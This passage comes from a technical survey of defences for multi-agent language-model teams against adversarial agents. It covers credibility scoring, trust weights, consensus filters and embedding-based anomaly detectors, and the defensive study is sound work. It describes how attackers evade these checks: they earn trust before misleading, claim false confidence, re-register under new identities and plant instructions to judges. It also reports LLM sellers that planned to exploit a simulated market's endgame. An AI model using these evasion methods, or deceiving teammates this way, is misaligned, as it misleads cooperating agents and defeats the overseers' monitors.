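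The three values add up to −1, the team's reward. To make the contributions add up to 1, the system divides them by −1, which reverses their signs. The update then multiplies them by the reward, −1, which restores the original signs. A therefore gains credibility and B and C lose it, even though A was outvoted.

Computing the Shapley value requires a reward for every subset of the team, or 32 subsets for five agents. If the agents communicate, each subset would also have to hold its own discussion. For these teams, the judge instead reads the messages and estimates each agent's contribution as a number between 0 and 1.

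### Two rounds by hand

Suppose two honest agents and three liars all start with a credibility of 0.5, and η is 1. For simplicity, the coordinator adds up the credibility behind each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. The liars always agree on a wrong answer. The judge has the reference answer, so it gives a reward of −1. It puts each liar's contribution at 0.3 and each honest agent's at 0.05.

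| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest agent | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
| Each liar | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.245 |
| Honest total | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Liars' total | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.74 |

The liars win the first two rounds, but in the third the honest agents outweigh them and the team answers correctly. With η at 0.1, the team would give 16 wrong answers before its first correct one.

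The team recovers because the reward depends on a reference answer, not on the team's own vote. If the judge had accepted the majority's answer as correct, the first reward would have been 1. Each liar's score would then have risen to 0.65 and each honest agent's only to 0.525, and the gap would have kept growing. The reference answer serves the same purpose as the trusted thermometer in the warehouse example.

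The published formula doesn't quite match the paper's examples. In one of them, the score of an agent that contributed 0.15 to a wrong answer rose from 0.4593 to 0.4617, but the formula would have lowered it. The figures fit well if η is 0.1 and the system first subtracts an equal share, 0.2 in a team of five, from each contribution. That version would raise the honest agents' scores in the worked example instead of lowering them. Recovery would take 17 wrong answers instead of 16.

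### Results with an adversarial majority

In the main experiments, Ebrahimi and colleagues used teams of two honest agents and three adversarial ones instructed to give plausible wrong answers. All five agents and the coordinator ran on the same small model, and the judge was GPT-4o mini. For each question, the system drew six communication links at random. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first with a coordinator that did not see the credibility scores and then with one that did.

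| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (multiple-choice maths and statistics) | MATH (harder maths) | Open research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.5 → 47.5 | 20.5 → 35.5 | 33 → 40 | 1 → 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 → 12 | 12 → 21 | 6 → 11.5 | 72 → 86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65 → 75.5 | 17.5 → 43 | 65, no gain reported | 42 → 59 |

When the agents instead communicated in a chain ordered by credibility, accuracy rose by 5 to 20 points in eleven of twelve cases and fell by 7 points in the twelfth. The models are old and weak by current standards, so the gains matter more than the accuracy levels.

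The other baselines were a single honest agent that answered after the discussion, a majority vote, and a method that picks the answer most similar to all the others. On the multiple-choice questions, credibility scoring stayed at about 31% accuracy with one to four adversaries among the five agents, while these three baselines never exceeded 24%. That is a real advantage, but guessing among four options would score 25%. Credibility scoring also came first in a separate test with four adversaries, but only its team had a chain ordered by credibility, so the ordering may explain part of the gain.

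On GSM8K, the majority vote did better than credibility scoring, even though most of the team was adversarial. Some adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion, either because honest agents persuaded them or to avoid exposure, so the three adversaries didn't always cast three wrong votes. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may be harder to sway. They attribute credibility scoring's weaker result to errors in estimating contributions, which sometimes gave adversaries too much weight.

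The experiments measured the accuracy of the team's answers but didn't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Anyone who wanted to flag agents would still have to choose a cut-off for the scores.

### An agent that earns trust first

An attacker can also earn a high score through good work and then exploit it. Suppose all five agents have the maximum score of 1, with η at 0.1. One of them misleads the team, and the judge assigns it the whole contribution. The published formula lowers its score to 0.9. If it then gets a fifth of the credit for each right answer, six right answers bring it back to 1, so it can mislead the team on one question in seven indefinitely.

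Sarmenta's formula has a similar weakness because it assumes a fixed rate of cheating. A saboteur that works honestly for months has its highest credibility when it starts to cheat. If 10% of its tasks are spot-checks, the master will catch it after about ten tasks on average, and can then discard the false results and have other workers redo them. But a team of language-model agents may already have acted on a false result by then.

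*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on teams with a single attacker. Each agent's trust weight was the square of its accuracy on ten warm-up questions with known answers, so an agent that got 80% right received 0.64. The other agents saw these weights next to each message and were told to follow the high-trust consensus. An ordinary attacker did badly on the warm-up, but an adaptive one knew which questions were the warm-up, answered them correctly, and then began to mislead the team.

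The table shows how often the attacker turned an honest agent's right answer into a wrong one, on questions that the honest agents got right without an attacker.

| Model | No trust weights, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Warm-up and random checks, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
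| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Once the attacker had earned a high trust weight, fixed weights were worse than none, because the honest agents had been told to defer to the attacker. The last column shows results for a remedy much like Sarmenta's spot-checks, in which the system kept updating trust on a random 20% of questions. This helped every model a lot, but three of the five still did worse than they had with no trust weights and an ordinary attacker.

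The checks also cover only each agent's first answer, before any discussion. An attacker could presumably pass them by answering correctly at first and then arguing for a different answer. Abedini and colleagues also mention that an attacker might interfere only with particular decisions that the test questions don't cover.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks each agent's current answer as well as its record. Before the team decides, a small language model estimates whether each answer is correct, and a second model checks for signs of manipulation. The system also measures how far the answers agree. It gives a suspicious answer less weight, however good the agent's reputation, and keeps a penalty on the agent for the next three tasks.

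The *MiniRep* experiments used teams of ten agents, three of them malicious. On programming tasks where the attackers first built up a reputation, *MiniRep* beat the best of seven other methods in five of eight conditions, tied in two and lost in one. It won by only one to three percentage points. On a set of maths problems, it averaged 62% accuracy across all attacks, compared with 54% for the best alternative. Checking the current answer seems to help most when the checker can judge that answer well.

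An agent may betray others without instructions from an attacker. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which language-model sellers depended on their reputations. It reports that every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad reputation would no longer harm it. The sellers stated these plans when the experimenters probed their reasoning.

### New identities and newcomers

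In the same market, 63% of sellers showed an intention to return under a new identity. The liars in the worked example would have good reason to do this, since their scores had fallen to 0.245 and a new agent starts at 0.5.

Sarmenta's limits on the error rate depend heavily on whether projects can enforce bans. If 20% of workers are saboteurs, 10% of the work is spot-checked and each worker does 50 pieces, permanent bans limit the error rate to about 1.8%. If saboteurs can leave after 20 pieces and return under new names, the limit rises to about 10%. For projects that can't enforce bans, Sarmenta used a stricter formula for a worker's credibility, 1 − f/k, where f is the fraction of saboteurs and k is the number of spot-checks the worker has passed. After six checks, this gives a credibility of 96.7% instead of 98.5%.

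A designer can remove the incentive to return under a new identity by giving newcomers little trust, but this also penalizes honest newcomers. Sarmenta's scheme handles this fairly well. A worker with no record has a credibility of 1 − f, or 80% in the example, and the master accepts its results once enough other workers confirm them. The newcomer can contribute from the first day, but the project has to repeat work because the newcomer's reliability is uncertain.

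*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) takes a more generous approach in a system where agents' reports can trigger an investigation. A new agent starts as if it had already made two valid reports and one false one, so its reputation is 2/3. One false report lowers its reputation to 2/4, and the agent's reports can then no longer trigger an investigation on their own. Two valid reports bring its reputation back up to 4/6. An honest newcomer can recover from a mistake, but a banned agent that gets a new identity also returns to 2/3.

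*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) examines systems that estimate an agent's reliability at one skill partly from its record in another, which counts at a reduced weight β. If an agent has B past tasks in the old skill, with an average score of o, and none in the new one, its estimated reliability is βBo/βB. The weight and the number of tasks cancel, leaving o. A single faked success in note-taking can therefore give an agent a perfect rating for phone tasks, and limiting how much evidence it can collect doesn't prevent this.

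Starting every agent with some fixed evidence would prevent the cancellation. For example, with the two valid reports and one false report from the norm-enforcement scheme, and β at 0.05, one borrowed success would raise the estimate only from 0.667 to 0.672.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the identity problem by assuming agents keep the same identity across tasks. They also assume the system knows which model each agent runs on, and they cap the combined influence of agents that share a model. The cap would limit an attacker who registers many copies of one agent, provided the registry is accurate.

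### Weak agents and unreliable judges

Credibility scores measure how useful an agent has been, so an honest agent can score low. If a weak but honest agent argues for a wrong answer and the team accepts it, the agent loses as much credibility as a malicious agent with the same influence. Ebrahimi and colleagues intend this, since they want to reduce the influence of both adversarial and low-performing agents. This is a sensible way to weight answers, but using low scores to identify Byzantine agents would wrongly flag honest ones.

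Spot-checks cause the same problem if one failure means expulsion. Sarmenta's workers ran calculations that an honest computer would normally get right. An honest language-model agent that is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing ten checks. Comparing its error rate with that of other honest agents on similar questions would be fairer, but telling a subtle liar from a weak agent would then take many more checks.

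The judge has more influence than the agents, because it decides the reward and, in teams that communicate, the contribution scores. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, Qwen2.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five.

GPT-4o mini also had trouble judging code. It often gave full marks to programs that didn't work, even though it had a reference solution and a set of tests. On 50 problems, a single Llama agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the team with credibility scoring solved 12% or 16%, depending on how its agents communicated. The obvious remedy is to run the tests instead of asking a model to read them.

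A biased judge can do more damage than a noisy one. In the worked example with η at 0.1, a wrong answer multiplies each liar's score by 0.97 if the judge detects the error and by 1.03 if it doesn't. If the judge accepts slightly more than half of the liars' wrong answers, their scores will rise over time. An attacker might cause this by writing in a style that the judge tends to score highly, or by placing instructions to the judge in the messages it reads. Ebrahimi and colleagues hide the contribution scores from the agents to make such gaming harder.

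They also suggest using several judges. That would help if the judges made independent mistakes, but Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes, so a panel of similar models could share the same bias. Questions with known answers are a better safeguard where they exist, and a designer can use them to test the judge as well as the agents. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede, though, that if the judge is strong enough to be reliable, giving it the task directly might be more effective.

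## Filtering answers when honest language-model agents disagree

Credibility scores require a judge and a record of past tasks. A new team has no record, and its members may have to decide for themselves which of their peers' answers to use. Each agent can ignore the answers it trusts least, much as W-MSR discards extreme numbers. But honest language-model agents often disagree, so a filter that removes unusual answers will also remove honest ones.

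### How often honest agents disagree

In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer tested agreement with a game in which agents have no reason to prefer any outcome. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, it sends the others a number and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeed if the vote passes when all the honest agents hold the same number, and at least one honest agent started with that number.

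With no Byzantine agents, a simple program could succeed in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number. Language-model agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 such runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Qwen3-14B also did worse when its instructions warned that some agents might be Byzantine, even though none were. Its success rate was 59.1% with that warning and 75.4% when the instructions said that every agent was honest.

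Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. They instructed the Byzantine agents to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. The success rate collapsed with even one Byzantine agent. The honest agents usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a corrupted value.

The voting rule probably explains some of this. If three or four Byzantine agents never vote to stop, the game can end early only if all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round. One line in the honest agents' instructions may also have contributed, because it said that *all* agents had to propose the same value, which a Byzantine agent can easily prevent. The Byzantine agents also had to send everyone the same message, so the experiment didn't test the effect of equivocation.

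A stalled discussion is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. More than half of the groups with no saboteur failed as well.

Honest agents also disagree when a question has a right answer. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) had eight honest agents judge whether evidence supported a climate claim, refuted it or was insufficient. All eight ran on GPT-4o mini, with instructions that varied in emphasis. They were unanimous on only 20 of 50 claims. On the other 30, at least one honest agent must have disagreed with whatever verdict the team reached, so a monitor that flagged every dissenter would have flagged an honest agent each time.

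The honest agents' explanations varied even more. Xu and colleagues represented each explanation as a vector encoding its meaning and measured its angle from the centre of the honest explanations. The median honest explanation was 30° away, and a tenth were more than 57° away. They also tested attackers that gave the same verdict as most honest agents but corrupted the reasoning. The median angle for these attacks was between 33° and 49°, depending on the type. A cut-off of 57°, which would keep 90% of honest explanations, would therefore admit more than half of the attacks of every type.

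A stricter output format may help. In a small pilot with eight tasks, it reduced the spread of honest answers about twenty-fold without bringing the attackers' answers any closer to the honest ones.

### Trimming extreme proposals

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar number game with 15 honest agents on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The agents did not vote on when to stop, and a run succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number after a fixed number of rounds. Under the 3f + 1 bound, 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven Byzantine ones. With only two Byzantine agents, the honest agents agreed in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on the settings, compared with 60% to 90% when there were none.

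This is consistent with the bound, which means only that some procedure for reaching agreement exists. A language model told to move towards most of the other proposals isn't following that procedure.

Anand and Pappas then added an ordinary program that removed the f highest and f lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them. With f set to the true number of Byzantine agents, the success rate rose to nearly 100%. The filter kept working even with more Byzantine agents than the bound allows, because exceeding the bound guarantees only that some attack can succeed. These attackers didn't know about the filter and proposed values towards the ends of the range, which it removes. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker could evade it by proposing values within the range of the honest agents' proposals.

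Trimming also helped when no agent was Byzantine. With f set to 6, agreement rose from 60% to 100%, even though the filter discarded twelve honest values in every round. The remaining values were close together, which made agreement easier. Discarding honest values does no harm in this game because the agents can agree on any number, but a list of suspects based on those discards would have contained only honest agents.

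### How Self-Anchored Consensus works

A wrong answer to a maths problem needn't be unusually high or low, so trimming by size won't reliably remove it. Lee and colleagues' method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), has each agent rank answers by how likely it thinks they are to be right. No agent leads the group. Each agent first answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1, then repeats four steps:

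1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer. The prompt tells it to solve the problem independently before judging, and it ignores any confidence the sender claims.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, and either keeps its own answer or revises it.

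Suppose F is 3, and an agent rates its own answer 0.8 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Four of these ratings are below 0.8, so the agent discards the three lowest-rated answers and keeps the one rated 0.6. If it had rated its own answer only 0.2, it would have discarded just the answer rated 0.1. This means that an agent that is confident in a wrong answer can discard three correct ones.

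With seven agents and six rounds, SAC makes 91 calls to a language model, compared with seven if each agent simply answered once.

### F-local attackers and robust networks

SAC limits the number of Byzantine neighbours an agent may have, rather than the total number in the network. A set of Byzantine agents is F-local if no agent outside the set has more than F neighbours in it.

Suppose agents A, B, C and D form a ring, in that order, and each can communicate only with its two neighbours. If A and B are Byzantine, C and D each have one Byzantine neighbour, so the set is 1-local even though half the agents are Byzantine. If A and C are Byzantine instead, B has two Byzantine neighbours, so the set is not 1-local.

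The network must also stay connected after filtering. With F set to 1, each agent in the ring may discard one neighbour's answer. A and D might discard each other's answers, and B and C might do the same. The ring would then split into two pairs, A with B and C with D, that learn nothing from each other.

Adding a link between A and C prevents this. A now receives answers from both C and D and can discard only one of them. The network is 2-robust because, in any two separate groups, at least one member has two or more neighbours outside its own group. In general, SAC needs an (F + 1)-robust network, so that at least one outside answer remains after an agent discards F. W-MSR needs a (2F + 1)-robust network because it trims answers from both ends.

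Adding links gives agents more information, but it also lets Byzantine agents send false answers to more agents. With the extra link, if A and B are Byzantine, C has two Byzantine neighbours, so that pair is no longer 1-local.

### What SAC guarantees

Lee and colleagues give two guarantees for an (F + 1)-robust network with an F-local set of Byzantine agents. They count weak models as Byzantine here and call the remaining agents reliable. First, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it would give to any reliable agent's answer. Second, whichever answers the agents discard, at least one agent's information can reach all the others, directly or through other agents.

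Both guarantees are weaker than they may seem. The first relies on the agent's own scores, so an agent that scores a reliable agent's correct answer at 0.2 may also keep a false answer that it scores at 0.2. In the second, the agent whose information reaches everyone could be the adversary.

The first guarantee can also fail for weak agents. If a weak agent scores its own answer 0.3, an adversary's answer 0.4 and every reliable neighbour's answer 0.9, it keeps the adversary's answer, because it discards only answers that score below its own. The proof works for reliable agents, whose own answers count towards the minimum.

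Neither guarantee implies that the agents will agree or be right, so Lee and colleagues can set F to 3 in a team of seven without contradicting the classical bound, which allows only two Byzantine agents. They acknowledge that SAC depends on the agents' ability to recognise correct answers, and that an overconfident weak agent may discard the answers that would have corrected it.

### Weighting answers by confidence: CP-WBFT

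SAC ignores agents' claims about their own reliability. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, instead rely on confidence. Their method, CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), gives every answer a confidence between 0 and 1, and an agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The system then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

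Zheng and colleagues measure confidence in two ways. The prompt-level probe asks the agent how confident it is. The hidden-level probe averages the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes) over the answer and passes the result to a classifier trained on right and wrong answers. On maths problems outside the training data, the best classifiers correctly labelled about 84% to 85% of answers.

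In the main experiment, six of the seven agents were "Byzantine". The team still answered all ten maths questions and all ten safety questions correctly in every network layout when it used the hidden-level probe. With the prompt-level probe, it got nine or ten of the maths questions right but only two to four of the safety questions.

The six "Byzantine" agents were weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 8B, that tried to answer the questions rather than attack the system, so these results only appear to break the classical bound. The six didn't lie about their confidence, send contradictory messages or collude. In the prompt-level maths tests, the average accuracy of all seven agents before any discussion was between 59% and 70%, so the six must have been right more than half the time.

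The hidden-level tests were harder in one respect, because the six weaker agents started with wrong answers to every question. But Zheng and colleagues had chosen the questions to separate the two models, and the probe only had to recognise the one good answer. This is useful, especially when most of a team is mistaken, but the 3f + 1 bound covers agents that may do anything, so it doesn't rule out finding one expert alongside six truthful agents that are wrong.

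The hidden-level probe also uses a model's internal activations, whereas the Byzantine generals can't inspect a traitor's thoughts. An attacker that runs its own model could presumably submit false activations, so the probe is more credible when a trusted operator runs all the models.

Self-reported confidence is much easier to fake. Suppose six honest agents answer 42 with a confidence of 0.9, and one adversary answers 17 and claims a confidence of 1. Every honest agent connected to the adversary adopts 17. Even if none did, 17 would win the final comparison because its average confidence is 1, against 0.9 for 42. Since the comparison uses averages, adding more honest agents with confidence below 1 would not change the result.

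CP-WBFT gives less weight to low-confidence answers but does not identify bad agents. Zheng and colleagues present the probes as a way to identify problematic agents, and a monitor could treat low confidence as a sign of trouble. However, a monitor that relied on self-reported confidence would flag honest agents that express doubt and miss an adversary that claims to be certain.

### Testing both methods against a false claim of confidence

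Lee and colleagues tested this weakness by giving adversaries a false confidence of 1. Most of their teams had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, but the teams for HMMT-25, a set of competition maths problems, had four strong agents and three adversaries. The table shows results in per cent for networks where every agent could communicate with every other. The second and third columns show how often a majority vote among the non-adversarial agents was right after six rounds.

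| Test (strong model) | CP-WBFT | SAC | Strong agents, before and after SAC | Weak agents, before and after SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems (GPT-4o mini) | 49 | 78 | 81 → 78 | 26 → 34 |
| MATH-500 (Qwen3-4B) | 47 | 75 | 68 → 72 | 42 → 55 |
| AIME 2025 (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 0 | 77 | 74 → 67 | 67 → 72 |
| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6-sol) | 10 | 93 | 100 → 93 | no weak agents |

Under CP-WBFT, one adversary reduced the agents' average accuracy on AIME 2025, another set of competition problems, from 62% before they communicated to zero afterwards. Lee and colleagues attacked only self-reported confidence, so these results don't show how the hidden-level probe would have performed.

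SAC did far better, but it didn't always improve on having no discussion. The strong agents became less accurate in three of the four tests. On HMMT-25, all four strong agents had solved every problem alone, so a simple four-to-three vote would have been right every time. SAC lowered accuracy to 93%. Weak agents gained more, by 5 to 13 percentage points.

The adversary was also fairly crude. It replayed answers from unrelated queries, so an agent that could solve the problem had a good chance of rejecting them. A persuasive but subtly wrong solution would be a harder test, because the agents would have to find the error. Lee and colleagues list the single type of adversary and the small teams of seven or nine agents as limitations.

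SAC doesn't identify Byzantine agents either. Each agent decides privately which answers to discard, two agents may discard different neighbours' answers, and nobody keeps a record from round to round. Discards would also be poor evidence that an agent is Byzantine. In the teams with one adversary, each agent could still discard up to three answers (F = 3), so an agent that used all its discards removed answers from at least two of its five honest neighbours, even if it also discarded the adversary's.

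### Combining evaluators' scores: DecentLLMs

In SAC, each agent relies on its own judgement, which may be poor. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system that pools the judgements of several evaluators. Worker agents answer a question independently. Each evaluator then gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for factual contradiction, fabrication, logical consistency, consistency with the instructions, and consistency with the context. The system picks the answer with the highest combined score across evaluators.

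A Byzantine evaluator can give an accomplice full marks and everyone else zero. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, showed that a single corrupted judge can bias a plain average without limit. Capping scores limits the damage one evaluator can do, but several can still shift the average a long way.

DecentLLMs therefore uses the geometric median. It treats each evaluator's five scores for an answer as a point in five-dimensional space, and finds the location with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' points. As with an ordinary median, moving one extreme point further away has little effect on the result.

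Jo and Park tested this with eight honest evaluators, ten workers, one of which was Byzantine, and an increasing number of Byzantine evaluators. The system chose a correct answer from an honest worker with up to six Byzantine evaluators, but chose the Byzantine worker's answer with seven.

Jo and Park describe seven colluding evaluators as beyond the method's limit, even though the other eight of the 15 were honest. This is probably because each evaluator pulls the geometric median towards its own scores with equal force, whatever the distance. The eight honest evaluators pull in slightly different directions, so their combined force can be less than that of seven colluders with identical scores, who all pull in the same direction.

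The published scores suggest that an ordinary median of each answer's total scores would have done better here than the geometric median. It would have withstood all seven Byzantine evaluators, giving the Byzantine worker's answer 39 out of 100, behind two correct answers that tied on 66. An average would have failed with six Byzantine evaluators, one fewer than it took for the geometric median to fail. This is only one question, but it shows how disagreement among honest evaluators can remove the protection that an honest majority is supposed to provide.

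Honest evaluators disagreed widely, giving one wrong answer total scores ranging from 17 to 94. Another wrong answer came fourth overall with a combined score of 83, while a correct one received 56. The Byzantine worker was relatively easy to mark down because it inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. Jo and Park acknowledge that the system would be more vulnerable if honest scores varied widely and a Byzantine answer looked good, and they suggest that evaluators could debate their scores to reduce the variation.

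On 100 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, DecentLLMs scored 71%, compared with 64% and 50% for two systems in which agents vote on a leader's proposal. For those two systems, Jo and Park assumed that the leader's answer would rank about a third or halfway down the list, rather than running the systems in full, so the size of the advantage depends on that assumption.

Chu credits Jo and Park with an impossibility proof, but their paper doesn't contain one. It proposes a protocol, takes the geometric median's tolerance from earlier work and reports experiments. Chu also lists the paper twice in the references, with different co-authors each time.

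DecentLLMs chooses an answer without identifying bad workers or evaluators. Unlike SAC, it keeps signed records of the answers and scores on a blockchain, and Jo and Park suggest using these records later to change the membership of the two groups. An investigator could use them to find an evaluator that always gives one worker 100 and the others zero. An evaluator that added 20 points to an accomplice's answer would be much harder to detect, since honest evaluators differed by as much as 77 points on the same answer.

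## Finding outliers in messages and in model activations: BlindGuard, XG-Guard and AcMAS

Comparing agents' answers or scores leaves out most of what they write. An agent that gives the same answer as its peers may still tell another agent to hand over personal data. BlindGuard and XG-Guard look for outliers in the full text of the messages, and AcMAS looks for them in the models' activations.

### Turning a conversation into a graph

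A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. To represent a conversation as a graph, designers make each agent a node and draw an edge from agent A to agent B if B reads A's messages. An embedding model converts each message into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Messages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Each node stores the embedding of what its agent wrote, and each edge can store the embeddings of the messages sent along it.

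Some designs put more into the graph. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents tools as well as agents as nodes, so a call to a tool that an agent has no permission to use appears as an edge that shouldn't exist. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses a graph that changes over time to follow an error as it spreads.

A graph neural network (GNN) updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours. Suppose agents A, B and C form a line, and each has a single number instead of an embedding. Each layer moves every agent's number halfway to the average of its neighbours' numbers.

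| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| After one layer | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| After two layers | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After two layers, A's number reflects C's, although A and C never communicate. A real GNN replaces the fixed averaging with weights that it learns from examples. Mixing an agent's number with its neighbours' can also hide an outlier. In the table, C started 8 away from the others and ended only 1 away from B.

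### G-Safeguard: learning from labelled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained a GNN on conversations in which they had planted attackers and labelled every agent. After each round, the network estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker. During training, its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct label. For a real attacker, the penalty is 0.11 if the network estimates a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it estimates 0.1.

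When G-Safeguard flags an agent, it deletes the agent's outgoing edges, so the others stop receiving its messages. Wang and colleagues trained the network on teams of eight and used it without retraining on teams of 20 to 80. After three rounds in a team of 65, 51% of agents were behaving maliciously or answering incorrectly with no defence, compared with 12% with G-Safeguard.

The detector is much weaker against attacks not in its training data. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, tested it on agents with false information in their memories. Its AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.96 when trained on such attacks, but 0.60 to 0.64 when trained on prompt injection.

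### BlindGuard: training without attacks

Miao and colleagues trained BlindGuard on normal conversations alone. It describes each agent with three lists of numbers joined end to end: the embedding of the agent's own reply, the average embedding of its neighbours' replies, and the average for the whole team. Joining the lists preserves differences that averaging them would smooth out. A small neural network then condenses the joined list into a shorter one. The team average is the same for every agent, so it can't identify an outlier by itself, but it gives the network something to compare each agent with.

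The network still needs examples of bad agents, so BlindGuard makes artificial ones. It picks some honest agents at random and alters their embeddings:

x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖

Here x is the original embedding, ‖x‖ is its length and ε is a list of random numbers that sets the direction of the change. Miao and colleagues set α to 0.8, so the change is 80% as long as the embedding. With hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to x, so the change turns the embedding by about 39°. The network is then trained by contrastive learning, which teaches it to place honest agents close together and the altered ones far from them.

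Randomly changing a message's embedding imitates a lie only crudely. If an agent says Groundhog Day is on 15 March instead of 2 February, most of its sentence stays the same, and the embedding presumably shifts in a direction related to dates. Miao and colleagues chose contrastive learning over an ordinary classifier partly because they expected artificial attackers to differ from real ones.

In use, BlindGuard's suspicion score for an agent is the negative of its average similarity to everyone in the team, including a similarity of 1 to itself. Suppose a team has five honest agents and three attackers, with a similarity of 0.9 between agents on the same side and 0.2 between agents on opposite sides. The honest agents average 0.65 and the attackers 0.48, so the attackers look more suspicious. With five attackers and three honest agents, the averages swap and the honest agents look more suspicious.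 BlindGuard therefore needs an honest majority, like other methods that compare each agent with the group.

Miao and colleagues also applied this scoring rule to the original embeddings, without any training. On memory attacks, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.75, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the full method, so almost all of BlindGuard's success on these attacks comes from identifying the agent whose reply is least like the others'. Training helped more against prompt injection, where it raised the AUROC by 7 to 20 points in three of the four team layouts and lowered it by 3 points in the fourth.

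### XG-Guard: sentences, tokens and the theme of a dialogue

A short malicious phrase may barely affect the embedding of a long, otherwise normal reply. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this with XG-Guard, which examines individual tokens as well as whole replies. They call the whole-reply analysis "sentence-level", even when a reply has several sentences.

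At both the sentence and token levels, XG-Guard uses a GNN to combine an agent's embeddings with those of its neighbours, then adds the agent's own embeddings back in so that its distinguishing features aren't lost. It averages the results across the team to get the theme of the dialogue at each level. An agent's sentence score is its distance from the sentence-level theme, and its token score is the average distance of its tokens from the token-level theme. In training, the network learns to match agents with the theme of their own conversation rather than the theme of another conversation chosen at random. Like BlindGuard, XG-Guard needs no examples of attacks.

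XG-Guard calculates a new theme for every conversation, so it doesn't compare a discussion of arithmetic with one about public holidays. But attackers' messages also contribute to the theme. According to Pan and colleagues, the token-level theme is especially vulnerable because it is so sensitive to distinctive words. The attackers' vocabulary can pull the theme towards them, which makes the honest agents look like the outliers.

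XG-Guard tries to correct for this when it combines the scores. It first rescales both by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and then calculates:

total = s + c × t

Here, s is the sentence score, t is the token score and c is the covariance between them. After the rescaling, c is roughly the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose an agent has a sentence score of 1.5 and a token score of 2. If c is 0.8, its total is 3.1. If c is −0.5, meaning that the two scores tend to rank agents in opposite orders, its total is 0.5, because the token score now counts in its favour.

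This weighting makes a large difference, and adding a second signal can make detection worse if the two are combined badly. On tool attacks in teams arranged as a tree, the sentence score alone had an AUROC of 0.91. A simple average of the two scores reduced it to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while the covariance formula raised it above 0.99.

The token scores also help explain why an agent was flagged. XG-Guard gave high scores to phrases such as "find the personal details", which an investigator could check. It sometimes gave high scores to punctuation marks too, because the embedding of a comma picks up some meaning from the words around it.

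### Two scores from one text

XG-Guard's two scores aren't independent evidence, even when they agree, because both come from the same reply and embedding model. XG-Guard also adds the sentence embedding to every token embedding before scoring, so the token score partly contains the sentence score. If an honest agent's reply is unusual because it is the only correct one, both scores will probably rise.

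The covariance formula doesn't correct for this overlap. If the token score were an exact copy of the sentence score, c would be 1 and every agent's total would double, leaving the ranking unchanged. If the token score were useful but unrelated to the sentence score, c would be close to 0 and XG-Guard would give it almost no weight. With likelihood ratios, by contrast, a copy would add nothing and a useful independent score would add a lot.

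A high correlation can still be a good sign, because two accurate scores will both be high for attackers and low for honest agents. But two scores will also correlate if they make the same mistakes about honest agents. To distinguish these cases, designers would have to measure the correlation among honest agents alone, whereas XG-Guard measures it across everyone in the conversation. The formula is best understood as a check that higher token scores indicate attackers. Even that check relies on the sentence score ranking agents correctly. If it doesn't, the formula can reverse a correct token score.

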